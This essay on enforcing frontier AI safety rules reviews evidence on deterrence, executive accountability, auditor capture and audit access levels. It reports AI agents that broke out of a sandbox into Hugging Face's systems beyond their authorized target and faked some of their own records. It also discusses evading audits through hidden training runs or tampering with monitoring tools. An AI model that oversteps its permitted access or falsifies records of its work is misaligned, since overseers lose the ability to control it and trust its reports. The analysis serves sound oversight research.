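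Combined measures had a slightly stronger deterrent effect, averaging 0.114 for companies and 0.096 for individuals. Both averages were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Of the 25 averages that Simpson and colleagues calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence but only four were significant.

Even these modest figures may be too high, because less rigorous studies and those that relied on self-reports tended to find more deterrence. There is also a bias in the other direction. Regulators punish the worst companies most, so data from a single point in time can make punishment look ineffective. Few of the studies followed companies over time, which would help separate cause from effect.

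Simpson and colleagues call their overall findings inconclusive. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department page based on their review, rates these strategies "Ineffective", which is too harsh. The rating relies on three averages for companies, drawn from five, ten and 18 studies. For regulatory policies, it uses an average that showed no effect (from 18 results) but omits one that showed a large and significant effect (from eight results). It also omits the findings on combined measures.

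Two years later, some of the same researchers published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a smaller analysis of 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend regular inspections that include some education or cooperation with the industry, alongside other measures.

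### Catching offenders or punishing them harder

Neither review cleanly separates the chance of being caught from the size of the penalty. They come closest when they compare punishments with regulatory policies, which include inspections, and that comparison mildly favours inspections. Research on ordinary crime gives clearer evidence that the likelihood of being caught generally deters people more than a longer sentence does. Doubling the 10-year maximum in the FRONTIER Act would therefore probably achieve less than doubling the share of violations that the government discovers, although the two have equal effects in Becker's formula.

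A long maximum sentence does not guarantee many prosecutions either. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and one section created a new securities fraud crime with a maximum sentence of 25 years. The Justice Department reported only about 50 prosecutions under that section in its first five years, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

Simpson and colleagues also found that, in one set of studies, punishment was associated with less financial crime among companies but more among individuals. They treat this only as a hint that punishing companies works better, and another set of studies of individuals did not find the same increase. Still, the research gives little support to those who would rather jail executives than fine companies because they assume that threatening individuals must work better.

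Most of this evidence comes from companies and offences very unlike those in frontier AI. A factory may discharge too much waste every month, and it can change its practices after an inspector fines it. A frontier developer might cause one catastrophe or none, so it can't learn from a series of fines. But a regulator watching only about five developers could catch a much larger share of lesser violations than one watching thousands of factories.

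### Executives who sign for their companies

Sarbanes-Oxley also made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' financial reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the section 302 version of this duty through civil cases. Section 906 makes a false certification a crime, with up to 10 years in prison for signing knowingly and up to 20 for signing wilfully. An AI law could make an officer certify a developer's safety report, as early versions of California's SB 1047 would have done.

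Prosecutors lost the first big test. They charged Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, with directing a fraud of about $2.7 billion and falsely certifying the accounts. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, the lawyer Timothy Hoeffner explained that if the jurors had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, a finding of false certification would have followed logically. Scrushy's signature had not helped prosecutors prove what he knew, which was the hardest part of the case.

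Civil cases over false certificates have not been much of a threat to big companies either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) reports on a study of more than two decades of SEC cases, which found that the overwhelming majority of those alleging false certificates named executives of smaller companies. Leaders of large companies like the frontier developers have seldom faced such a case.

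Having to sign a certificate may still lead an honest executive to ask more questions first, and prosecution figures can't measure how often that happens. The requirement would also be easier to enforce in AI, because a regulator that received five certificates a year could check every one.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

British anger at bankers after the 2007–2008 financial crisis led to an unusually direct criminal law. According to Kingsley Napley's *Recklessness law will not stop bankers getting away with it* (2014), Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, thought the law was needed because the bankers involved had "got away with it".

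Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* makes it an offence for a senior manager of a bank, a building society or some types of investment firm to take, or fail to prevent, a decision that causes the institution to fail. The prosecution must also show that the manager knew the decision might cause the failure and behaved far below the standard reasonably expected of someone in that job. The maximum sentence is seven years.

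The offence came into force in March 2016. The barrister Gerard Forlin told New Law Journal that he would be very surprised if anyone was ever convicted, but that the offence might discourage recklessness. In September 2024, a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no record of any prosecution, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Financial Institutions* (2024).

It is much harder to know whether the section 36 offence discouraged recklessness, because very few British banks have failed since 2016. In 2023 the Bank of England used its rescue powers to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC, but that crisis began at the American parent. Senior bankers may have become more careful because of the offence, but they may equally have responded to stricter rules on how much capital a bank must hold, or been lucky.

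A law against causing an AI catastrophe would probably leave the same uncertainty. Twenty years without a prosecution could mean that the law was working perfectly or that it had no effect.

Prosecutors would also have trouble proving such a case. A bank's board usually decides collectively, and a bank that fails has often made several bad decisions in a falling market. Doyle's *The Reckless Senior Banker* leaves open whether reckless bankers would be held to account under the new offence. According to a document from the FCA, which regulates financial conduct in Britain, the director of the Serious Fraud Office found that incriminating emails stop somewhere in middle management. The record at OpenAI might look similar, since different people handled the June alert and the decision to restart testing in July.

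### Naming the responsible executive

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime on the same day as section 36. The regime requires a written statement of each senior banker's responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban managers who break its rules, but those managers do not face prison. Hickman (2024) concludes that the regime has made senior managers feel more responsible, though people still disagree about its enforcement and its effect on culture.

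Australia introduced a similar scheme for banks in 2018. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* draws on a survey and 41 interviews with executives and the people who report to them at 15 organisations. The study found that executives felt more accountable under the scheme and managed risks more actively and carefully. However, executives have a reason to describe themselves as careful, and Simpson and colleagues found that self-reports tend to show more deterrence than official records.

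This evidence applies to AI better than the record of section 36 does, because a named executive can become more careful before any catastrophe or trial. A law could require each frontier developer to name the person accountable for keeping its agents isolated. At OpenAI, that person would have had good reason in June to ask about any alert involving the sandboxes. The evidence does not show that adding a prison term would make the person even more careful, because the British and Australian schemes seem to have had their effect without one.

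### Deaths at work

Laws on workplace deaths more closely resemble the failure-to-prevent offence that Slabe proposes, because they punish carelessness that causes serious harm. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows an unlimited fine when the way an organisation manages its activities causes a death and grossly breaches its duty of care. The law applies only to organisations, and senior management's failings must be a substantial part of the breach.

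In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Act, after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist. The company had eight employees. The court fined it £385,000, more than its yearly turnover, and gave it ten years to pay. Most of the companies convicted since then have also been small or medium-sized. The director of a small company may have sent the worker into the trench himself, a decision that may have passed through several managers in a large one.

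Australian laws can also penalize individuals. Queensland's first conviction for industrial manslaughter came in 2020, after a reversing forklift killed a worker at Brisbane Auto Recycling. The court fined the company 3 million Australian dollars. Its two directors admitted a separate offence of reckless conduct and received ten-month suspended prison sentences. This was another small business, whose directors were closely involved in the work.

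Nobody can easily tell how many lives these laws have saved. Deaths at work in Britain had been falling for decades before the 2007 Act, as heavy industry shrank and safety rules improved, so a further fall does not show that the Act worked. Workplace accidents are at least common enough for researchers to compare one year or state with another, whereas AI catastrophes would be too rare for such comparisons.

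Failure-to-prevent offences can also go unused for years. Britain created two such offences for tax evasion in 2017, and RUSI's *Corporate Criminal Liability* found no prosecutions in the following years. The tax authority brought its first charge in 2025, against an accountancy firm. Companies may have improved their controls before then, but they had little reason to think prosecutors were checking.

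### Scapegoats, paperwork and unwanted jobs

If the evidence reaches only middle managers, the punishment may too. Companies already seem to go easier on their leaders. In IESE Insight, George Serafeim's co-author on a paper about who pays for white-collar crime reports that senior male executives who commit offences tend to be punished more lightly than junior offenders. A badly drafted AI crime could make this worse, because the engineer who advised letting a test continue may have left a message saying so, while the executive who set the deadline may have left no record.

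Lawmakers can reduce that risk by limiting personal liability to people with the authority to stop a dangerous activity, much as the Sanders and Casar bill apparently would for company staff. An employee who warned a manager in writing should also have a defence if the manager overruled the warning.

Fear of punishment can also produce defensive paperwork. *SMCR*, by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that senior managers understand how they could be held to account, but that some critics think the regime has led firms to focus on recording decisions instead of looking at their culture. Banks have an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint is believable. An AI executive could likewise commission a long safety report mainly to show a jury. Some of that paperwork would be useful, because a clear record of who saw an alert and what they did about it would have helped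 OpenAI in July.

Formal compliance can make a company less likely to hold its leader responsible. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies that had to correct published accounts before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 of the Act requires companies to assess their financial controls, but some were exempt. After the Act, exempt companies became more likely to replace the chief executive following a correction, while similar companies bound by section 404 became less likely to. Compliance may have reassured investors, so boards felt less need to dismiss anyone. An AI developer that has passed every required safety check might similarly be less likely to replace its chief executive after a serious incident.

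Some good people may refuse jobs that carry a risk of prison. *Held to account*, from AIMA, a trade association for investment managers, found evidence that some future leaders in finance will turn down senior roles because of the personal accountability. What people say they will do is weak evidence, especially when their industry dislikes the rule. Banks have also still managed to fill these posts. But an AI developer has far fewer candidates to choose from. A careful researcher who knows that nobody can guarantee a model's safety might decline to run the safety team, and someone more confident might accept.

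Higher pay would not fully solve this, because it would attract people who underestimate the danger as well as those willing to bear it. Basing the crime on conduct the person controls would protect them better. A head of safety can avoid lying to a regulator or defying an order, but can't be sure of preventing every accident.

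## Whether auditors who work inside a firm stay independent and find problems

Research on corporate crime suggests that catching more offenders deters crime better than punishing them harder. Auditors inside AI companies could help catch offenders, but only if they notice problems and are willing to report them. An auditor who spends every day at a company learns which alerts matter and which engineer to ask about them. She also makes friends there, hears the company's side of every argument, and may hope to work there later.

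Evaluators tend to stress how much they can learn by working inside a firm. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this argument, since it wanted embedded work and has since got some at OpenAI, but the dates of the incident support it. Gyges (2026) worries more that evaluators will sympathize with the people they check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he concludes flatly that it is not, partly because METR's staff are so close to the people they would be checking.

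### Capture by money and capture by culture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Writers now use "regulatory capture" more broadly, for any case in which an overseer drifts towards serving the firms it oversees, even if nobody takes a bribe.

Some capture is financial. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the client pays her and can replace her, or if she hopes the client will hire her. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit-rating analysts who left to work for companies they had been rating. Before leaving, the analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies' judgements would suggest.

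The hope of a job can also make an overseer stricter, because a bank may want to hire an examiner who knows the rules well. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks were paying for expertise more than rewarding past favours.

Cultural capture is harder to spot. The law professor James Kwak argues that regulators pick up the opinions of people they identify with, look up to or see often. An evaluator embedded at an AI company may have studied with its researchers, admire their work and eat lunch with them every day.

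Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when an auditor had been to the factory before. The auditors were not assigned at random, so differences between the factories may explain part of the result.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

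An experiment in India avoids that problem. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system on 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random to use the new system.

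The new system made several changes at once. It assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then remeasured the pollution at some of the plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants cut their pollution in response by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more honest only where the new rules applied, so the improvement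 did not depend on finding better people.

This is the best evidence that private auditors can audit honestly if their incentives change. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, Gujarat later adopted random assignment, and the researchers promoted their findings at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The experiment has two limits as a guide to AI. Treated plants got all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Also, nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a model will escape control by measuring it again, as a technician can with smoke. A second team could still check simpler claims, such as whether a sandbox blocks internet access or whether last month's security alerts reached a manager.

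The Gujarat auditors also made short visits, so Duflo and colleagues tested a way to keep money from biasing auditors, but not a way to prevent the sympathy that grows over months of working in the same office.

### Inspectors who visit and examiners who stay

Government inspectors can improve safety without forming close relationships with the firms they inspect. California's workplace safety agency used to inspect randomly chosen businesses in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected businesses, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers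 found no sign that inspected businesses lost jobs or sales.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that, according to Arnold Ventures, targeted workplaces with some of the highest injury rates in the country. They reported in a 2023 paper that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9 per cent. They calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing its targets better.

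A second Gujarat experiment, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2018, also found that it helps to know where to look. They doubled the number of government inspections at some plants but made the regulator assign the extra ones at random, and compliance barely improved. The regulator's staff already had a good idea which plants were the dirtiest, and the researchers estimated that inspections the staff chose cut pollution three times as much as random ones. On the whole, the inspectors used their discretion to find the worst offenders, though they could have used it to protect their friends.

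The closest evidence on overseers who stay at a firm comes from banking. Each Federal Reserve district concentrates its examiners on its largest banks, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than in one with larger banks, such as New York. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this to compare similar banks that received different amounts of attention. The banks that examiners watched more closely held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but grew just as fast and were just as profitable.

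Other researchers have studied what happens when examiners move away. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found that after a US regulator closed a field office, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied an office supervising savings and loan associations, which mostly lend to home buyers. The office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, and most of its supervisors didn't go with it. The associations it covered then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

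Closing examiners' offices did quite a lot of harm, which suggests that closeness doesn't usually make examiners too friendly with the banks. But a closed office also means fewer hours of examination, and these examiners had the power of the state behind them and worked near the banks rather than inside them. The studies support giving AI companies plenty of expert attention more clearly than they support having auditors work in any particular place.

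### Three failures with overseers already in place

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water. Resident inspectors from the NRC, the nuclear regulator, had worked at the plant while the acid was leaking.

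Warning signs had appeared for years, including rust-coloured deposits on the lid and air filters that clogged every day or two. A resident inspector knew about the deposits in 2000 but did not see how serious they were, according to later inquiries. In autumn 2001, after other reactors had developed cracks, NRC staff at headquarters drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep running until a planned shutdown in late March, and the NRC settled for mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the company money, but the NRC's chairman disputed this. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about how well it had inspected the lid.

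The New York Fed supervised some of the biggest banks in the 2008 crisis. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses, and managers who weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. One employee told him they "saw the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

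Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She later claimed that her superiors pressed her to change that finding and fired her for refusing. The New York Fed denied this. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, so no court decided who was right.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. In 2021, supervisors criticised its plans for handling a sudden loss of deposits, and in 2022 they began preparing a formal agreement to make it improve. They hadn't finished the agreement when customers withdrew $42 billion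 in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the delay partly on a culture in which supervisors felt they had to gather more evidence and reach a consensus before they acted.

| Failure | Did the overseers see the problem? | Were they independent? | Did they act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Not on site in 2000. Headquarters suspected cracks in 2001 | Doubtful, if the inspector general was right about the company's costs | No, the NRC accepted a delay |
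| New York Fed before 2008 | Partly | No, they deferred to the banks | No, managers softened the findings |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Mostly, though they underrated the danger | Probably, since the review blamed caution and not favours | No, they were still drafting |

Nobody seems to have bought these overseers with fees or jobs, so the Gujarat reforms would not have saved the reactor lid or the bank. In every case, they lacked the will to act on a warning when acting would cost a company money and the warning might turn out to be wrong. AI overseers would find this even harder because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, and a cautious official could always ask for one more test. They might also have very little time. OpenAI's agents, for example, were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days.

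Even when private evaluators are willing to report a problem, they depend on the company to act on it. A METR employee who finds something alarming at Anthropic can publish it, but only Anthropic can currently stop the work.

### Accenture and the Enron problem

The AI researchers who signed an open letter when Anthropic appointed Accenture objected to evaluators having other business with developers. According to the news agency AFP, they also wanted evaluators that frontier developers do not own or govern, and whose payment does not depend on what they find.

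Accenture has a conflict of interest because of its other business with Anthropic, which includes a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, its consultants would still have to recommend Claude to their clients.

Under Anthropic's own, narrower test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it passes. Anthropic expects to spend at least $200 million a year on the work, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in yearly revenue.

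Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, could have made the same argument. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Enron as a warning about auditors who earn consulting fees from the companies they audit. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. The total was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who looked after Enron depended on it heavily. In 2001 Andersen took one of its own accounting experts off the account after Enron complained about him. How much the people doing the evaluation rely on the client matters more than how much the whole firm does, and Faculty, the Accenture business that will evaluate Anthropic, is much smaller than its parent.

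Similar doubts surround companies that sell data to AI developers and also rank their models, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* pointed out in 2025.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, has ties to two developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control. Goodfire could still be tempted to please either OpenAI, the company it evaluates, or Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

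### METR's money, friends and job offers

METR refuses payment from AI companies, and CNBC (2026) reports that it took none for investigating the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. METR now seems able to afford this. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. At $400,000 a year per evaluator, $71 million would pay more than 175 evaluators for a year. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so finding experts is probably a bigger problem for it than paying them.

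Critics have questioned where METR's donations come from and who works there. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Research on factory audits gives this view some support.

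METR's published work is reassuring so far. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might already be speeding up research. Few outsiders could have checked this, so a lenient evaluator could easily have let it pass.

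METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work, so even an unpaid evaluator who wants to be invited back has something to lose. For a recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary but approved the final text itself. Letting a company remove secrets this way seems defensible, but the arrangement seems risky if the edits soften conclusions, and readers cannot tell which happened.

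The most serious conflict of interest may be that evaluators have worked for, or hope to join, the companies they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair works at Transluce, another of OpenAI's evaluators, has written a 19-page standard for independent evaluations. On its checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer. Bak-Coleman complains that it doesn't cover people who recently left the developer or hope to join it. He cites METR's own disclosure that one person on its autumn assessment of Anthropic had been talking to Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still an accurate "No". He also found a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous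 four years.

Such moves would be hard to avoid altogether, because people who have never worked at a frontier developer may not know where a careless one would cut corners. Brundage, who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Dreksler and colleagues (2026), worked at OpenAI before he became one of the best-known advocates of outside audits.

### When the company manages its evaluators

Developers can also influence an evaluation by having a say in who conducts it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI must in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is fair. OpenAI's need to keep spies away from its models would justify security checks, but the company should not be able to reject someone for asking awkward questions, as Enron did.

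Ordinary conversation with staff is one of the main advantages of working inside a company, and OpenAI has limited it. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. In October it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whichever account is correct, engineers now have a reason not to raise concerns. Under these rules, evaluators risk becoming sympathetic to the company while hearing little that they couldn't have learned from documents.

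Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two further ideas that developers and evaluators have discussed: having company employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators inside one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would protect trade secrets, but it would divide an already small pool of experts between companies and make each team more dependent on one host. Keeping separate teams within the same organisation, as METR does, has smaller drawbacks.

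### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the possible reforms, changing who chooses and pays the evaluators has the strongest support, which comes from Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie would have developers contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company, to a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million a year, enough for 125 to 625 evaluators at $400,000 each. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the developers, could provide the first money and an independent nonprofit could run the fund. If the nonprofit's directors answered to the developers, the developers could still choose their evaluators, but as a group instead of individually.

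Randomly assigning auditors would help less in AI than it did among hundreds of factories, because developers will soon get to know all the auditors if only three or four organisations can do the work. It would still stop a developer from dismissing the strictest one. Congress could get most of the benefit by having the Commerce Department assign each large developer a verifier for a fixed term under the FRONTIER Act.

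Re-checking evaluators' work might be the best value, although the Gujarat experiment did not test re-checks separately. A government team could repeat a random tenth of an evaluator's tests and interviews without telling anyone in advance which tenth. It could also plant a false security alert, after telling one or two people at the company, to see whether the evaluator noticed and asked about it. Such checks would catch careless evaluators as well as biased ones. They would also work if the developer kept paying for the evaluations, as Anthropic does for now. The government would need a few experts of its own, but far fewer than if it did all the evaluations itself.

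The evidence on rotation is mixed. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often, and the study traced the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, not to hopes of a job. Examiners from elsewhere can evidently judge a bank differently. But new auditors also know less about the firm. In Italy, which has long required companies to change their auditors regularly, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited accounts was lower in a new auditor's first three years than later.

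Embedded auditors can fail to follow up on a known risk when experienced colleagues leave. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's London office lost more than $6 billion on bad trades, although American regulators kept about 110 examiners at the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed had recognised the risk years earlier and planned to examine the office, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 had replaced much of the team, and those who left took their knowledge with them. AI evaluators should therefore rotate a few at a time, perhaps after two or three years, so that someone on the team always knows what earlier evaluators were worried about.

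Cooling-off periods have the least evidence behind them. Since 2004, senior examiners at US bank regulators have had to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. The evidence on rating analysts suggests that such a rule could prevent some favours, but Lucca and colleagues' findings suggest that the problem may be small among bank regulators. A long wait would also be harder on AI evaluators, because about five companies do most of the work they are trained for, and some good people would refuse the job.

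A narrower rule would have almost no downside. Anyone who starts talking to a developer about a job should leave the evaluation that day, and the report should disclose it. US law already makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters affecting a company they are negotiating with for a job. That law would cover government supervisors inside AI companies from the start, while private evaluators currently rely on their own organisations' policies.

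None of these rules would make a timid official act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were independent enough to write 31 warnings, and a deadline might have helped them more than a new ethics policy. The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, but none for the Commerce Department to respond. Congress could require the department to send a signed, written answer within a few days, with a copy to the inspector general and reasons if it decides to do nothing. Having to sign that answer would make it harder for an official to put off a decision by asking for more tests.

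## What auditors can see, and whether access can be arranged safely

Even an independent auditor can miss a danger if the company shows her too little. When Wijk and colleagues first went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, the company gave them about 80 transcripts of its agents' work. They had about 1,300 by their third visit, and only then learned that agents had successfully faked some of their own records. But an auditor can leak what she sees or have it stolen, so developers have a good reason to limit access, which they can also use as an excuse.

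### Six kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. The table lists types of access roughly from least to most intrusive, though a company may let an auditor interview its engineers long before it lets her inspect the weights.

| What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | What it leaves open | What a leak would expose |
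|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to her queries | Will the model help with a cyberattack if someone asks? | Whether a cleverer request would get more, and whether safeguards are hiding an ability | Little, apart from what an unreleased product can do |
| Versions without safeguards | What could a criminal do if the safeguards failed? | Whether further training would make the model more dangerous | Use of a dangerous model until the company cuts off access |
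| Reasoning traces and logs | Did the model know it was breaking the rules? | Whether the written reasoning is complete and the logs are intact | Text that competitors could train on, and perhaps passwords or customer data |
| Weights and internal activity | Does the model have abilities that its answers don't show? | What most of the internal activity means | If the weights leak, the whole model, permanently |
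| Training data and records of training runs | Has the company trained a model it did not disclose, or trained one on the test questions? | How the finished model will behave | Much of the recipe for a rival model |
| Documents, messages and interviews | Who saw a warning, and what did they do about it? | Whether the technical claims in the documents are true | Business plans, security weaknesses and personal information |

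To an outside auditor, a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent can look much like one that doesn't know. Suppose an auditor who can turn the safeguards off finds that a model answers two out of 100 dangerous biology questions with them on and 85 with them off. She then knows that safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and can spend her remaining time trying to bypass them. If the model answers only five with them off, she has less to worry about.

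A criminal who has a model's weights can also retrain it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, its researchers retrained copies to see how dangerous someone else could make it. METR (2025) reviewed their method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI's guidelines covered only recommendations about catastrophic risk that the company could carry out within 14 business days.

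Reasoning traces are text that a model writes while it works out what to do. An agent in the July incident wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". That is good evidence that it recognised the limits of its task, and a list of its actions could not have shown this. But a trace contains only what the model wrote down, which may not include the real reason for what it did.

With white-box access, auditors can look for patterns of internal activity that accompany lying, or retrain a model to bring out abilities it did not show. Researchers still can't interpret most of what they measure, so this access is less useful today than it may become.

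Auditors can use records of training runs to detect a secret model through compute accounting, which means checking whether known projects account for all the computing power a company used. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. If a tenth of that is unaccounted for, the company could have hidden a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, but not one of 10^26. A company with a million chips could hide the larger run in a tenth of its computing power over the same period.

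For the Hugging Face break-in, auditors would have needed much more ordinary records than the model's weights, because the warnings in June were in OpenAI's alerts and internal messages.

Findings about how a company makes decisions also stay true for longer than the results of model tests. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect model tests to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. They rate these tests as the most expensive and most disruptive to a launch. Audits of who can approve or stop a project cost less and go out of date slowly, but they reveal little about what a model can do.

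### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would become feasible. The two dates in 2027 are uncertain and assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Time | Main access | What could still escape notice | Feasible |
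|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, reasoning traces, control over some safeguards, a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing and incident records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
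| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, safety-related messages, all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

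A high level does not mean that a company is safe, because an auditor with complete access could be very confident that the company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at limited assurance. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits to reach that level. Most evaluators could only query a model, and most did not examine it again after the company changed it. The paper recommends limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as the next goal for the leading companies. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a bigger market for audits, but the paper's criticism also applies to their own work.

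Practice has since become harder to place on this scale. METR's standing arrangement at Anthropic gives it a level of access to staff conversations and internal systems that is closer to high assurance, but it doesn't cover the design of the neural networks, which white-box access to every model would presumably include.

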